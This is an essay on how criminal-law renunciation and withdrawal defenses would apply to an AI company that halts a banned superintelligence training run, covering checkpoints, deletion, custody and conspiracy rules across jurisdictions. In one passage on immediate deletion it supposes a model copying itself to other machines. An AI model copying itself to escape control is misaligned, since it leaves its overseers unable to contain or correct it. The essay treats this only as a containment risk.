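If the software could train for 100 days without help, managers who started it expecting it to succeed would have a finished attempt on day 1. If the run would fail without constant attention, the attempt would be unfinished, and the staff could, in principle, abandon it by stopping work.

Software can handle many of the failures in a real training run, but engineers still have to deal with some. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation, it had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs in which automated systems often handled restarts well. However, engineers often had to investigate numerical errors themselves,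 and finding the cause could take days.

People also interrupt training on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts across the company's training jobs in three months, mostly to improve the code or test new settings. A run that everyone walked away from on day 70 might therefore stop within hours or continue for weeks.

Managers who are unsure whether the run can finish unattended should assume their attempt is finished. In any case, several people will usually have taken part, so each must normally prevent the crime to be excused. Doing nothing is occasionally enough. A BGH decision in Omnilex (2011) excuses a participant who voluntarily withholds his contribution, knowing that the crime cannot succeed without it. The only engineer who can repair a crashed run might qualify, but a chief executive probably would not.

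An executive does not have to halt the run himself. The gas case suggests that he can telephone the data center and ask the operator to halt it, provided the operator does so. If the operator ignores him and the run produces the banned system, he has no defense. The BGH also requires the offender to start a new chain of events, according to a decision in Omnilex (2018). If a power failure had permanently ended the run before he called, he would have to rely on the separate rule for voluntary and earnest efforts, which is stricter because he cannot point to a successful result.

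After a halt, the model will not improve until someone restarts the run. Neither the German provision nor the Model Penal Code expressly requires the company to delete anything. But if the company leaves all 70 checkpoints in place, a prosecutor will cite them as evidence that it meant to resume, and a thief or disloyal employee could finish the training.

### What survives a halt

A checkpoint normally contains both the weights and the *optimizer state*, a running record of recent adjustments that the software uses in calculating how far to move each weight next. Wan and colleagues report that with Adam, a widely used training method, the optimizer state takes up six times as much memory as the weights.

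Suppose the model in the example run has a trillion weights and each takes two bytes. The weights would fill 2 terabytes and the optimizer state another 12, so 70 full checkpoints would take almost 1,000 terabytes. Deleting only the optimizer state would free most of that space, but it would leave a working model that an employee could carry out of the building on a portable drive. The company could usually resume training from the weights too, though the restart would be less efficient.

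The company may also have copies that are not on its list of daily checkpoints. ByteDance's system can save the model's state after every training step while slowing training by less than 0.9%, and it spreads the backups across different groups of machines. Meta's system lets restarted chips fetch the latest state directly from other chips. Cutting the power erases copies in working memory but leaves those on disk. The data center's owner may have automatic backups that the company cannot reach, and researchers may have copied a checkpoint to another cluster for testing.

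A company should not assume that deleting part of a model makes it useless. *All is Not Lost* (2025) describes a way to recover without a checkpoint when a machine failure wipes out one section of a model during training. The software replaces the missing section with an average of the neighboring sections and continues training. The repair is imperfect and slows training, and the experiments used models far smaller than the one in the example run.

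Engineers often train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a technique called *distillation*. If the company did this on day 65, the small model may have some of the large one's abilities, but a search for copied checkpoints would miss it because it contains none of the same weights. Someone with a saved collection of the large model's answers could also train another small model later.

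The company also still has its code, training data and recipe, meaning the choices about data, settings and order of training that made the run work. It can delete the files, but its engineers will remember much of what they learned.

### How quickly the run could resume

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that something fails every 18 minutes in a training run on about 100,000 chips. With the conventional method, every chip has to stop and restart from a checkpoint, which takes up to 10 minutes and leaves as little as 8 minutes of useful training in every 18. Their method lets most of the chips continue while a smaller group recovers, which cuts the delay to 3 minutes.

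A company that halts its run on day 70 and keeps everything ready could therefore resume training about ten minutes after changing its mind. These figures apply only if it still has the chips. If it has given up its lease, replacing them could take months, so cancelling the lease may do more to prevent a restart than deleting a few checkpoints.

Deletion delays a restart because the company has to repeat the training done since the newest surviving checkpoint. *PHOENIX* (2026) gives a small-scale example, a model with 2.3 billion weights training on 64 machines, where an ordinary restart took 150 seconds. One simulated failure came 2,366 steps after the last checkpoint, so the software would also have had to repeat 82 minutes of training, at about two seconds a step.

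The table shows the same calculation for the example run, assuming that the company has found every copy of the checkpoints it deletes.

| Checkpoints deleted | Newest one left | Training lost | Training still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 70 | None | 30 days |
| Days 1 to 69 | Day 70 | None | 30 days |
| Day 70 only | Day 69 | 1 day | 31 days |
| Days 60 to 70 | Day 59 | 11 days | 41 days |
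| All 70 | None | 70 days | 100 days |

A company could truthfully announce that it had deleted 69 of its 70 checkpoints and still lose no training progress, as long as it kept the latest one. Deleting every checkpoint from day 60 onwards would remove the ones that may have the prohibited capability, but if the day-60 test was right, the company could get the capability back by training the day-59 checkpoint for one more day.

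If the last 30 days would have cost $200 million, a day of training costs about $6.7 million. Replacing the day-70 checkpoint would cost that much, while repeating all 70 days would cost about $467 million. Deleting everything is therefore much better evidence that the company has given up than deleting only the last checkpoint, because a company that secretly planned to resume would be throwing away hundreds of millions of dollars. The evidence is weaker if the company can now do the same training more cheaply or has kept a copy.

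### Deleting the weights and proving it

An ordinary delete command often removes only the computer's record of where a file is, leaving the data on the disk until something overwrites it. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and replaced a 2014 edition. When NIST announced the new edition, it defined sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort".

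How much effort someone would put into recovering the data matters a great deal. Someone who buys a used laptop will not spend much to recover its old files, but a foreign intelligence service might spend a fortune to recover a nearly finished superintelligence.

Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarizes the guideline's three methods for disposing of stored data. *Clear* overwrites the storage that users can reach, which is enough against casual snooping. *Purge* uses techniques meant to prevent recovery even in a laboratory, and *Destroy* means shredding or burning the device. For weights this dangerous, a company should purge or destroy the devices that hold them.

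A company that rents its storage cannot shred the provider's disks, but it may be able to use *cryptographic erasure*, a form of purging. It encrypts the weights and later destroys every copy of the key. The encrypted files may remain on the provider's backups for years, but nobody can read them. This works only if the company encrypted the weights before anyone copied them and nobody else has the key. Training also requires an unencrypted version on the chips, so the company has to wipe the chips' memory and any temporary files.

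Proving that the weights were deleted is harder than deleting them. The 2014 edition of NIST's media sanitization guidelines included a sample certificate that recorded a device's serial number, the method used to erase it, who erased it, and who checked the work. These certificates would show that the company had erased the devices on its list, but not that the list was complete. The company would also need storage logs, network logs showing any large transfers, and written confirmation from the data center's owner.

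Before deleting each checkpoint, the company could record its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Nobody can rebuild the weights from the hash, but if a file turns up later, investigators can compare hashes to tell whether it is an exact copy. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so this check would not identify an altered copy.

US regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case with Everalbum, a photo app company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The order required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos and to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data that a weight-loss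 app had collected from children. In 2023 it required Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete facial recognition images and the algorithms built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

These orders cover both the forbidden material and what a company built from it. A ban on superintelligence could likewise cover distilled models. But a sworn statement is weak protection when the product is so valuable, and perjury charges come only after someone discovers the lie. An inspector would want to watch the deletion and search for other copies.

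### Orders to preserve and orders to destroy

The weights are also evidence. If the ban prohibits creating a system with a certain capability, testing the checkpoints is the best way to find out whether the company committed the full offense before it stopped. A company that created such a system on day 60 has the most to gain from deleting the weights, because they are the best proof that it renounced too late. Deleting them could hurt an innocent company, which might need the day-60 checkpoint to show that the test was a false alarm.

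Section 27 of ControlAI's draft lets the Home Secretary issue a notice forbidding a company from deleting or altering specified data or systems for a set period, if they may be relevant to an investigation or to other functions under the act. Section 30 makes it an offense to disobey the notice "without reasonable excuse", punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine or both. If a notice covering the company's checkpoints arrives on the morning of day 71, the company can no longer lawfully delete them that afternoon, even if its change of heart is sincere.

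Section 19 sets the same two-year maximum sentence for destroying information to conceal it, but only if section 12 or 13 required the person to keep or provide that information. Section 12 mostly concerns the records of companies that supply computing power, and section 13 concerns precautions that the government would prescribe for developers. A company that deleted its weights before receiving a notice might therefore avoid liability under section 19, unless the regulations had required it to keep them. But it could still be prosecuted for perverting the course of justice, an English common-law offense with a maximum sentence of life.

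Section 29 could conflict with a preservation notice. It lets the Home Secretary order a company to take any steps that are necessary and proportionate to prevent a serious security risk, even if the company has broken no law. Those steps could include deleting a model covered by the notice. The draft does not specify which takes priority, so the company would have to ask which one to obey.

Under subsections 17(6) to (8), a conviction for developing superintelligence leads to the forfeiture and destruction of items including the weights, training data, source code, research records and hardware, along with any copy or derivative of them. The court can spare specified items only if they are needed for an investigation or a case. "Derivative" probably covers a distilled model. "Hardware" could cover rented chips, and the draft has no express exception for an innocent owner, so a data center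 that rented out the chips could lose them.

These powers apply only after a conviction. If a country copied them and also adopted a renunciation defense, a company acquitted under that defense could keep its checkpoints. A legislature could prevent this by letting a court order the checkpoints destroyed even after an acquittal.

The American rule is much broader than section 19. Section 1519 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly destroy a record, document or tangible object with intent to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Congress passed it in 2002, after Enron's auditor shredded documents. It can apply before an investigation starts, because it also covers destruction "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. The maximum sentence is 20 years, the same as Sanders and Casar propose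 for developing superintelligence.

In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed section 1519. A fisherman had told his crew to throw undersized fish overboard before an inspector could measure them again. The court held that a fish was not a "tangible object" under the section, because the term covers only objects used to record or preserve information. A disk holding weights is such an object, so an AI company could not rely on *Yates*.

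The company's best answer to a section 1519 charge would be that it did not mean to obstruct anyone. A jury might well believe this if the company told the regulator beforehand that it planned to delete the model for safety reasons and kept its test results and messages, but probably would not if it wiped the disks overnight after an inspector called. Being afraid of the model would not necessarily excuse the company if it also wanted to hide the evidence.

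### Deletion, custody or supervised destruction

Deleting the weights immediately is the best protection against theft or a later change of mind. It also ends any continuing offense of possessing that model. But deletion is irreversible, and it leaves a court to rely on the company's own records of what the model could do. In New York or Tennessee, where the company has to prove its renunciation, it could easily lose the case without independent evidence.

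Sealed custody preserves the evidence. The company encrypts the checkpoints and gives up the key, so it can no longer run them. It should not keep them in its own safe, because it could then resume the run whenever it liked. It also should not split the key with the regulator so that decryption requires both halves. Neither side could then secretly use the model, but the company could make the evidence unreadable by destroying its half. It would be safer to divide the key between the regulator and a court-appointed custodian.

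Custody is also risky, because a criminal case can take years and the stored weights would be an obvious target for spies. Under section 25 of the UK draft, inspectors can copy data they find on the premises, and any copies of the weights would need guarding too. A ban on possession would also need an exception for companies that surrender a model, since otherwise they might have to choose between destroying evidence and continuing to commit a crime.

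Supervised destruction takes longer than immediate deletion but leaves a much better record. Inspectors could list the copies, test the checkpoints from around day 60, save the results and then watch the company erase everything. Sanders and Casar want their proposed agency to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Their bill should make clear that this includes unfinished models, because a company that stopped in time would not yet have built a superintelligence.

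In most cases, the company should halt the run at once, put the checkpoints into sealed custody and let the authorities supervise their destruction after testing. If investigators agree, the company could delete the optimizer states on the first day, since only the weights are needed to test the model. Deleting them would cut the data in custody from 980 terabytes to 140.

Immediate deletion makes sense if the company cannot secure the weights, for instance because an intruder is in the network or the model is copying itself to other machines. The company should still call the regulator first if it can, and keep the logs, hashes and test results. If a preservation notice under the UK draft is already in force, the company would have to argue that the emergency was a reasonable excuse under section 30. That argument would be much stronger if the regulator had been on the phone while the company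 deleted the weights.

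## Leaving a joint project that others may continue

A company that halts its run and seals its checkpoints has dealt only with the copies it controls. In the example run, its partner may have its own copy and may not want to stop. What the company must do about the partner depends on whether it wants to *renounce* the conspiracy or only *withdraw* from it.

Renunciation removes a conspirator's guilt for the agreement. Withdrawal, which means leaving the conspiracy, limits what a person is liable for afterwards, but they are still guilty of having made the agreement. An email can be enough to withdraw, whereas to renounce under the Model Penal Code, a conspirator has to make sure the crime does not happen.

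### Thwarting the plan and leaving it

Section 5.03(6) of the Code gives a defense to a conspirator who "thwarted the success of the conspiracy" in circumstances that show a complete and voluntary renunciation. "Complete" and "voluntary" mean the same as they do for attempt, but abandoning the effort is not enough. If one of four burglars goes home, the other three will probably carry on. The Code's drafters gave essentially this reason for the stricter rule, in commentary quoted in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #18* (2018), part of a proposed new criminal code for Washington.

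The company may have to thwart people it has never met. Under section 5.03(2), someone who knows that a fellow conspirator has made the same agreement with another person is also conspiring with that person, even without knowing who it is. If the partner mentioned that another laboratory would help with the last month of training, the company has to stop that laboratory as well.

Under section 5.03(7)(c), a person's part in the conspiracy ends once he tells the others that he has abandoned the agreement, or tells the authorities about the conspiracy and his own role in it. According to the explanatory notes in the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), this matters for the time limit on prosecution, which starts to run for him even if the others continue, but it does not acquit him. If a company emails its partner "we're out" on day 70, the time limit starts to run for that company,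 but it is still guilty of conspiracy if the partner finishes the system.

It also risks conviction as an accomplice to the completed crime, because it helped for 70 days. Section 2.06(6) excuses an accomplice who ends his involvement before the crime and either makes his help wholly ineffective, warns the police in time, or makes a proper effort to prevent the crime.

The two rules work poorly together. Suppose the company reports its partner on day 70, the authorities do nothing, and the partner creates the banned system on day 100. The company is not guilty of creating the system, because it gave a timely warning, but it is still guilty of conspiring to create it, because the plan succeeded. Because the Code grades most conspiracies as seriously as the crime itself, the warning may have helped the company little.

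New York makes a similar distinction between accomplices and conspirators. Under section 40.10(1), as FindLaw reproduces it, an accomplice to a completed crime has a defense if he withdrew beforehand and made a substantial effort to prevent it. Under subsection (4), a conspirator has a defense only if he prevented the crime.

### States where a serious effort is enough

Arkansas avoids this problem. Under section 5-3-405, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Renunciation of criminal purpose*, a conspirator has a defense if he thwarted the crime, or if he ended his participation and either gave the authorities timely warning or made a substantial effort to prevent the crime. The company that called on day 70 would have a defense to conspiracy in Arkansas even though nobody acted on the call.

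The requirement of a voluntary and complete renunciation comes at the end of the clause on substantial effort. A defendant who gave a warning because he was afraid of getting caught could therefore argue that the requirement does not apply to him, but a court might well apply it to warnings as well as substantial efforts.

Many states have relaxed the Code's rule for at least one of attempt, solicitation and conspiracy, according to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission. Arizona and Hawaii accept a timely warning or a reasonable effort for all three. Nebraska does so for conspiracy but has no renunciation defense to attempt, so an executive there could escape conviction for the agreement and still go to prison for the training. Ohio is the most lenient, because it excuses a conspirator who tells all the others that he is leaving. Tennessee is at the strict end, because it requires the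 defendant to actually prevent the crime.

The argument for the stricter rule is that the defense is a favor to someone already guilty of conspiracy, who should get it only if he has actually protected the public. The argument against it is that nobody should go to prison because the police were slow to act. That objection is stronger for AI than for most crimes, because a company may do everything it can and never learn that its partner kept a checkpoint on a drive in another country.

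But a company can also fake a substantial effort, for instance by sending its partner a stern letter that both expect the partner to ignore. A timely warning is harder to fake and gives the government a chance to act, so a legislature drafting a ban might accept the warning as a defense and leave out the more general alternative of a substantial effort.

The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission proposed a compromise that requires that the crime did not happen and that the defendant did something *sufficient* to prevent it. In the Commission's example, a man asks an undercover officer to assault someone, then regrets it and tries to talk the officer out of it. He has a defense even though the officer was never going to commit the assault. This wording would help a company that stopped a training run which, unknown to anyone, could never have produced the banned system.

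### Withdrawal under US federal law

Federal courts recognize withdrawal from a conspiracy, but a conspirator who changes his mind remains guilty of any crime he has already committed. Three Supreme Court decisions set out most of the rules on withdrawal.

*Hyde v. United States* (1912), a land fraud case, established that a conspirator keeps breaking the law for as long as the conspiracy lasts. To withdraw, he must do more than stop taking part; he must take affirmative action "to disavow or defeat the purpose" of the plan.

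In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), wallboard manufacturers were accused of fixing prices. The trial judge had told the jury that a company could withdraw from the conspiracy only by notifying every other member or reporting the scheme to the authorities. The Supreme Court held that this instruction was too narrow. A company could generally withdraw by acting inconsistently with the conspiracy's aim and communicating this in a way reasonably calculated to reach the other members. For example, a manufacturer that openly resumed undercutting its rivals might have withdrawn without writing to any of them.

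Under that standard, a company that publicly cancelled its project and gave up its chips could withdraw without formally notifying its partner. Many courts are stricter. According to vLex's *§29.09 Defenses*, an excerpt from a criminal law treatise, they usually require the person to tell each fellow conspirator that he is withdrawing, and some require him to talk the others out of the plan.

The third case involved Calvin Smith, a member of a group that sold drugs in Washington for about a decade. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, which had a five-year time limit for prosecution. Smith had spent the last six years of the alleged conspiracies in prison for another crime. He argued that he had left them more than five years before he was charged, and that once he produced some evidence of this, the prosecution had to disprove it.

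The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Smith in *Smith v. United States* (2013). Justice Scalia explained that the defendant must prove withdrawal on the balance of probabilities, because withdrawal does not contradict any element of conspiracy. He also thought this was fair, because the defendant knows what he did to leave, while the other conspirators will probably refuse to testify. The jury had seen proof of Smith's years in prison and heard testimony that he was no longer a member, but it still found no affirmative act of withdrawal.

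Scalia also wrote that withdrawal ends the defendant's responsibility for what the others do afterwards and starts the time limit for prosecution. A defendant who proves that he withdrew more than five years before the indictment therefore cannot be convicted. Otherwise he "remains guilty of conspiracy".

Under federal law, conspirators are responsible for crimes the others commit in pursuit of the plan. If the company stops participating without notice on day 70 and the partner finishes on day 100, prosecutors can charge the company over the finished system as well as the agreement. If the company withdrew properly, prosecutors can't hold it responsible for the finished system on that basis, though they could still argue that it aided the crime by supplying the checkpoint.

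### Several participants in Germany

German law punishes an agreement to commit a crime only if the crime is a *Verbrechen*, an offense that carries at least a year in prison. Under section 31 of the Criminal Code, someone who made such an agreement is not punished for it if he voluntarily prevents the crime. This would cover a partner that pulled out and stopped the project a week before training began.

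Once training has started, the participants are attempting the crime and section 24(2) applies. Under both sections, a voluntary and earnest effort to prevent the crime is enough if the crime fails for some other reason, or if the others commit it independently of what the person had contributed.

The rule about independent crimes works well in ordinary cases. If a man takes back the crowbar he lent to a gang and does his best to stop them, and they break in a month later with their own tools, he has contributed nothing to the burglary.

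The German requirement that the crime be independent of the company's contribution is hard to meet for training runs, because a checkpoint contains everyone's earlier work. If a partner finishes the run from the day-70 checkpoint, it uses 70 days of the company's computation, so the company cannot claim independence, however hard it tried to stop the crime. The company has a much better case if the partner has to start again with its own code and data. A company leaving a joint project in Germany should therefore care most about getting back its partners' copies of the checkpoint.

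### Four ways to leave the example run

In each hypothetical case, the company had not yet created the banned system by day 70, and everyone involved had meant to create it. Whoever leaves does so voluntarily and permanently.

**The company stops, but its partner continues from a copy.** The company tells the partner it is leaving, and the partner finishes the run on rented chips elsewhere. Because the company did not thwart the conspiracy, it is guilty of conspiracy under the Model Penal Code. Section 5.01(4) probably does not protect it from liability for the completed crime either, because that section provides a defense to attempt. To have a defense in Arkansas, the company would need to have warned the authorities or made a real effort to stop the partner. Asking a court on day 70 to freeze the partner's copy would probably have counted.

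Suppose instead that the partner's run fails on day 90 because of a bug. Under the Code, the company is still guilty of conspiracy because it did not itself thwart the plan. A German court would excuse the company's executives if they had made an earnest effort to stop the partner.

**An engineer resigns quietly.** She joined the project knowing its purpose, and on day 70 she resigns for "personal reasons" while the run continues. No version of the renunciation defense covers her, because she neither tried to prevent the crime nor told anyone about it. In federal court she could argue that she withdrew, since resigning was an affirmative act that her colleagues noticed. But absence alone is a weak argument, as Smith's years in prison show, and hers would be weaker still if she kept shares that would rise sharply in value if the run succeeded.

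If she had sent everyone in the conspiracy an email saying truthfully that she was leaving because she would not help build the system, Ohio law would excuse her from the conspiracy charge, and a federal court would probably accept that she had withdrawn. Under the Model Penal Code, the email would only start the limitations period for charging her with conspiracy.

**An engineer resigns and reports the project.** If inspectors halt the run on day 72 because of what she told them, she has thwarted the conspiracy and has a defense under the Code. If they file her report and forget it, she does not, although she did exactly the same thing. Arkansas would excuse her in both cases. (Clauses that protect whistleblowers are a separate matter, because they can apply to people who have committed no crime.)

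She should also be honest about her own part. In 2004 Joseph Nee, a student in Massachusetts, asked to meet the police and told them that another student, Kerns, planned to blow up their school. According to PastPaperHero's *Commonwealth v. Nee, 458 Mass. 174 (2010)*, he described the plot in detail but denied any involvement. The police arrested Kerns, and a judge later convicted Nee of conspiracy to commit murder. Even a court that accepted the renunciation defense might hesitate to apply it to someone who denied ever having a criminal purpose to renounce.

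**The data center cuts off access.** A data center that rents out chips on ordinary terms usually needs no defense, even if it suspects what they are for. Under the Code, a conspirator must have the purpose of promoting the crime, and selling something useful does not show that purpose. But suppose the data center accepted a share of the system's future profits instead of rent, then changed its mind on day 70 and locked the company out.

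Whether the supplier's withdrawal stops the project depends more on the storage than on the chips. If the supplier also locks the checkpoints and the company has no other copy, the company has to restart training from the beginning, and the project may well be over. If the company downloads its checkpoints before leaving, it can resume in another data center, and the supplier has only delayed the crime.

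The table shows how the rules apply.

| What happens | Defense to conspiracy under the Code? | Defense in Arkansas? | Position in US federal law | Excused in Germany? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company tells its partner it is leaving; partner finishes from a copy | No | Only with a warning or a substantial effort | Guilty of conspiracy, but not answerable as a conspirator for later acts | No |
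| Engineer resigns silently; run finishes | No | No | Guilty, and probably answerable for later acts | No |
| Engineer reports; inspectors end the run | Yes | Yes | Guilty of conspiracy only | Yes |
| Engineer reports; nobody acts and the run finishes | No | Yes | Guilty, but not answerable for later acts | No, if the system uses her work |
| Supplier locks chips and checkpoints; project ends | Yes | Yes | Guilty of conspiracy only | Yes |
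| Supplier locks chips; company finishes elsewhere | No | Probably | Guilty, but not answerable for later acts | Probably not |

### The partner who wanted to carry on

When the company halts the run over its partner's objections, the partner stays liable under section 5.01(4) as "an accomplice who did not join in such abandonment or prevention".

Under Section 5.01(3), someone whose conduct would make him an accomplice if the crime took place is guilty of attempt even if the other person never commits or attempts it. The partner therefore can't avoid guilt by arguing that the company gave up the crime it helped with, because its guilt comes from its own conduct and purpose.

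The defense is personal, so it protects a company that abandons a joint training run but not a partner that wanted to continue. Abandoning the run shows that the company is less dangerous than it seemed. It doesn't show the same about the partner, which would resume the run if it had the checkpoints. Excusing the partner would also give it less reason to help stop the run, since it could keep pushing for the system and rely on the company's defense if it lost the argument.

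The harder case is a partner that had privately decided to stop but had done nothing about it when it heard, on the morning of day 71, that the run was already over. The Code's wording seems to leave it guilty, because it took part in neither the abandonment nor the prevention. Its defense would also fail in Germany unless it had already made an earnest effort. A partner with doubts should therefore put them in writing and vote to stop as soon as it can. A court would face the same problem in identifying the motive behind a company's vote as it would on a charge of attempt.

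### Did the Model Penal Code take a wrong turn?

Cassidy and Massing (2012) argue in *The Model Penal Code's Wrong Turn*, a Florida Law Review article, that conspirators should have no renunciation defense and that the American Law Institute made a serious mistake by allowing one. They want undecided states to reject it.

They conclude that none of the Institute's practical reasons for the defense holds up. The Institute's main practical claim is that the defense gives people a reason to stop. That is open to doubt for an ordinary conspiracy, since few drug dealers read the penal code before deciding to quit, but an AI company has lawyers who would read the ban before day 1 and again on day 70. The doubt still has some force against the Code's own rule, because an engineer who cannot be sure of thwarting the project cannot be sure of a defense. This is a reason to prefer the Arkansas rule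 to the Code's rather than to abolish the defense.

Cassidy and Massing also argue that joining a conspiracy, unlike an incomplete attempt, does social harm in itself, so a conspirator deserves punishment even if he later backs out. Morrison (2014), in *Requiring Proof of Conspiratorial Dangerousness*, notes that lawyers overwhelmingly assume that conspiracies are a distinct evil, and cites an earlier critique arguing that nobody had shown this empirically.

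The assumption is fairly plausible for a joint training run, because the partners pool money and skill, and what they build survives when one of them leaves. But it is hard to see why their agreement should do more harm than 70 days of training. A state that followed Cassidy and Massing but kept the defense to attempt would excuse the training and punish the agreement that came before it. That defense would then be almost useless to a laboratory, because nobody trains a frontier model alone and executives of the same company can generally be guilty of conspiring with one another.

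The article describes renunciation as a kind of legislative grace that softened some of the harsher parts of conspiracy law. That may be right as history, but according to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, the Code's drafters also thought it would be inconsistent to deny conspirators a defense similar to the one accomplices had. Under the older rule, nothing a conspirator did later could clear him, while an accomplice who withdrew in time could sometimes escape liability for the crime itself.

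Cassidy and Massing would rather have states fix the most unfair parts of conspiracy law than add a defense to it. States could do both, and under an AI ban the reforms might not replace a defense. Morrison, for example, would make prosecutors prove that a conspiracy was dangerous. They could easily prove this about a company that had spent 70 days building a superintelligence, so the reform would not help the company if it then stopped.

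The renunciation defense has large implications for terrorism and national security, where groups plan in secret and the authorities therefore need insiders to talk, as Nee's case shows. Nee asked the court to recognize renunciation, and the court replied that this was up to the legislature. He was sentenced to two and a half years, with nine months to serve and the rest suspended, according to Justia's *Commonwealth v. Nee*. A lawyer would have to warn the next student in his position that talking to the police could lead to a conviction, and would have to give the same warning to an engineer who wanted to report a banned training run.

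## Reasons for excusing those who stop

No jurisdiction treats remorse as a complete defense, as Yaffe notes in *Criminal Attempts* (2014), so a thief who is sorry the next morning is still guilty of theft. Someone who abandons an attempt is in a similar position, because under the Model Penal Code he is already guilty of the attempt when he changes his mind. Yet Yaffe counts 26 American jurisdictions that follow the Code in acquitting him.

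Supporters of the defense usually argue that people who stop are less dangerous than they seemed, that they deserve less blame, or that the promise of acquittal gives people a reason to stop. According to Lippke's *Attempts and Renunciations* (2015), the Code's drafters relied on the arguments about danger and incentives. Lippke's own case for the defense rests on blame.

### Stopping as a sign that the danger has passed

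The argument from danger has two premises:

1. The law punishes an attempt because it shows that someone is dangerous.
2. Someone who freely and permanently gives up the crime has shown that he is less dangerous than the attempt suggested.

If both are true, much of the reason for punishing him has gone.

The first premise comes from the American Law Institute's 1985 commentary on the Code. According to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, part of a criminal law treatise, the commentary contrasts the danger of what a person did with the danger of the person, and concludes that "the proper focus of attention is the actor's disposition". That is why the Code lets the police arrest a man who is still scouting the bank. The Code also usually punishes attempts as severely as completed crimes, because a robber whom the police stop at the door has the same disposition as one who gets away with the money.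 If the law punishes people for their disposition, it should also take into account a change in that disposition.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) reasoned similarly in 1956 that someone who stops freely shows that his criminal will was too weak to carry out the crime, so he is less dangerous than he first appeared.

Lippke attacks the second premise. He imagines a sniper who lies in wait for a hated business rival, gets him in his sights and then walks away. Even if the sniper has realized that murder is wrong and throws his rifle in a river, his rage and his plan may return if the rival cheats him again next year. A man who has come that close to murder would need watching, whatever made him stop. Lippke argues that if the defense depended on how dangerous a person is, perhaps nobody in the sniper's position should have it.

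This objection sets too high a standard for the sniper. The law needs only evidence that he is less of a threat than a man who would have fired, not a guarantee that he will never try again. Throwing away the rifle is fairly good evidence of that.

The argument that those who stop are less dangerous is weaker for an AI company. A sniper who goes home is about as dangerous as he was before he bought the rifle, but a company that stops on day 70 keeps what it has learned and perhaps its checkpoints. It could be sincere about stopping and still be more dangerous than it was on day 1. A company's disposition can also change faster than a person's, because shareholders could replace the directors who voted to stop with others who never had doubts.

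The argument from danger supports acquitting a company only if the company has also dealt with the weights. Once the checkpoints are in sealed custody and the chip lease has ended, the company is much less dangerous, but as much because of what it has given up as because it has changed its mind.

### Stopping as a reason for less blame

According to the argument from blame, people should get the punishment they deserve, and someone who could have finished a crime but freely chose to stop deserves less punishment than someone who would have continued. This justifies a full defense only if the person who stopped deserves no punishment at all for the attempt, which is the hardest part of the argument to defend.

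Yaffe accepts the first two steps. He discusses Arin Ahmed, a Palestinian woman who set out to commit a suicide bombing. She got out of the car, saw mothers with their children, remembered an Israeli girl she used to be in touch with, and changed her mind. Most people would want the law to treat her differently from a bomber police had to wrestle to the ground.

But he thinks she should get a shorter sentence, not an acquittal. In his view, forbidding an act also forbids trying to do it. Suppose a father tells his daughter that she will get no ice cream if she jumps on the sofa, then catches her as she runs toward it. She still loses the ice cream, even though she only tried to jump. Likewise, someone who attempts a bombing has already done something the law forbids, and most of the reasons for punishing the attempt remain after she changes her mind.

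As Lippke describes Yaffe's book *Attempts*, Yaffe holds that a sentence should be heavy enough that the defendant, had she foreseen it, would have had sufficient reason by her own standards not to commit the crime. Yaffe argues that people who stop for moral reasons do not need the full threat to keep them from finishing. Lippke replies that this argument relies too heavily on the extra deterrence that longer sentences provide.

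Yaffe's more practical point is that acquittal leaves a judge nothing to weigh. In one New York case, George Taylor forced his way into a stranger's apartment with a knife and began to assault her sexually. He stopped after she persuaded him that he could be her boyfriend. The court said that his change of mind was voluntary but incomplete because he had only postponed the crime, though nothing suggested that he had. Yaffe thinks the judges were right to reject the defense but could not explain why. If abandonment could only reduce a sentence, they would not have needed to stretch the meaning of "complete". A court that disliked an AI company's reasons for stopping a training run would be tempted to do the same.

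Others share the view that stopping comes too late to remove guilt. Lippke cites Lee's *Cancelling Crime* (1997) when discussing the idea that pulling back does not cancel culpability already incurred. He also reports that the philosopher Antony Duff once supported a full defense but later argued that people who come perilously close to a crime have done wrong and deserve some punishment.

Lippke agrees that those who stop have behaved badly but denies that they deserve punishment for an *attempt*. He would reserve that punishment for people who would have finished the crime but for luck, such as a sniper whose rifle jams or who gives up when he sees a police car go by. A sniper who stops through a "relatively independent" exercise of reason and will has done what the law is meant to encourage, even if he did it out of love for his family or fear of prison. If he pointed a loaded rifle at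 someone, the court can still convict him of endangering that person.

That also seems the best version of the argument from blame for an AI company. A company that spent 70 days training a possible superintelligence may have put many people at risk, and stopping does not change that. A legislature could give the company a defense to attempt and still punish it for creating the risk, usually with a lighter penalty.

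Lippke's test would sometimes give different results from the Code's. He would excuse a sniper who resists the urge to fire but keeps his rifle and some intention of using it, because he has shown that he can control himself. A company that pauses a run out of conscience, without deciding whether to give up the project, might therefore qualify under Lippke's test, although its renunciation would be incomplete under the Code.

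Lippke might refuse the defense to a sniper who stops only because his rival's wife and children happen to step onto the porch. A company that halted training because its engineers stumbled on an alarming result would have the same problem. If the company had scheduled the test to decide whether to continue, it could answer that the result was part of its own deliberation, not luck.

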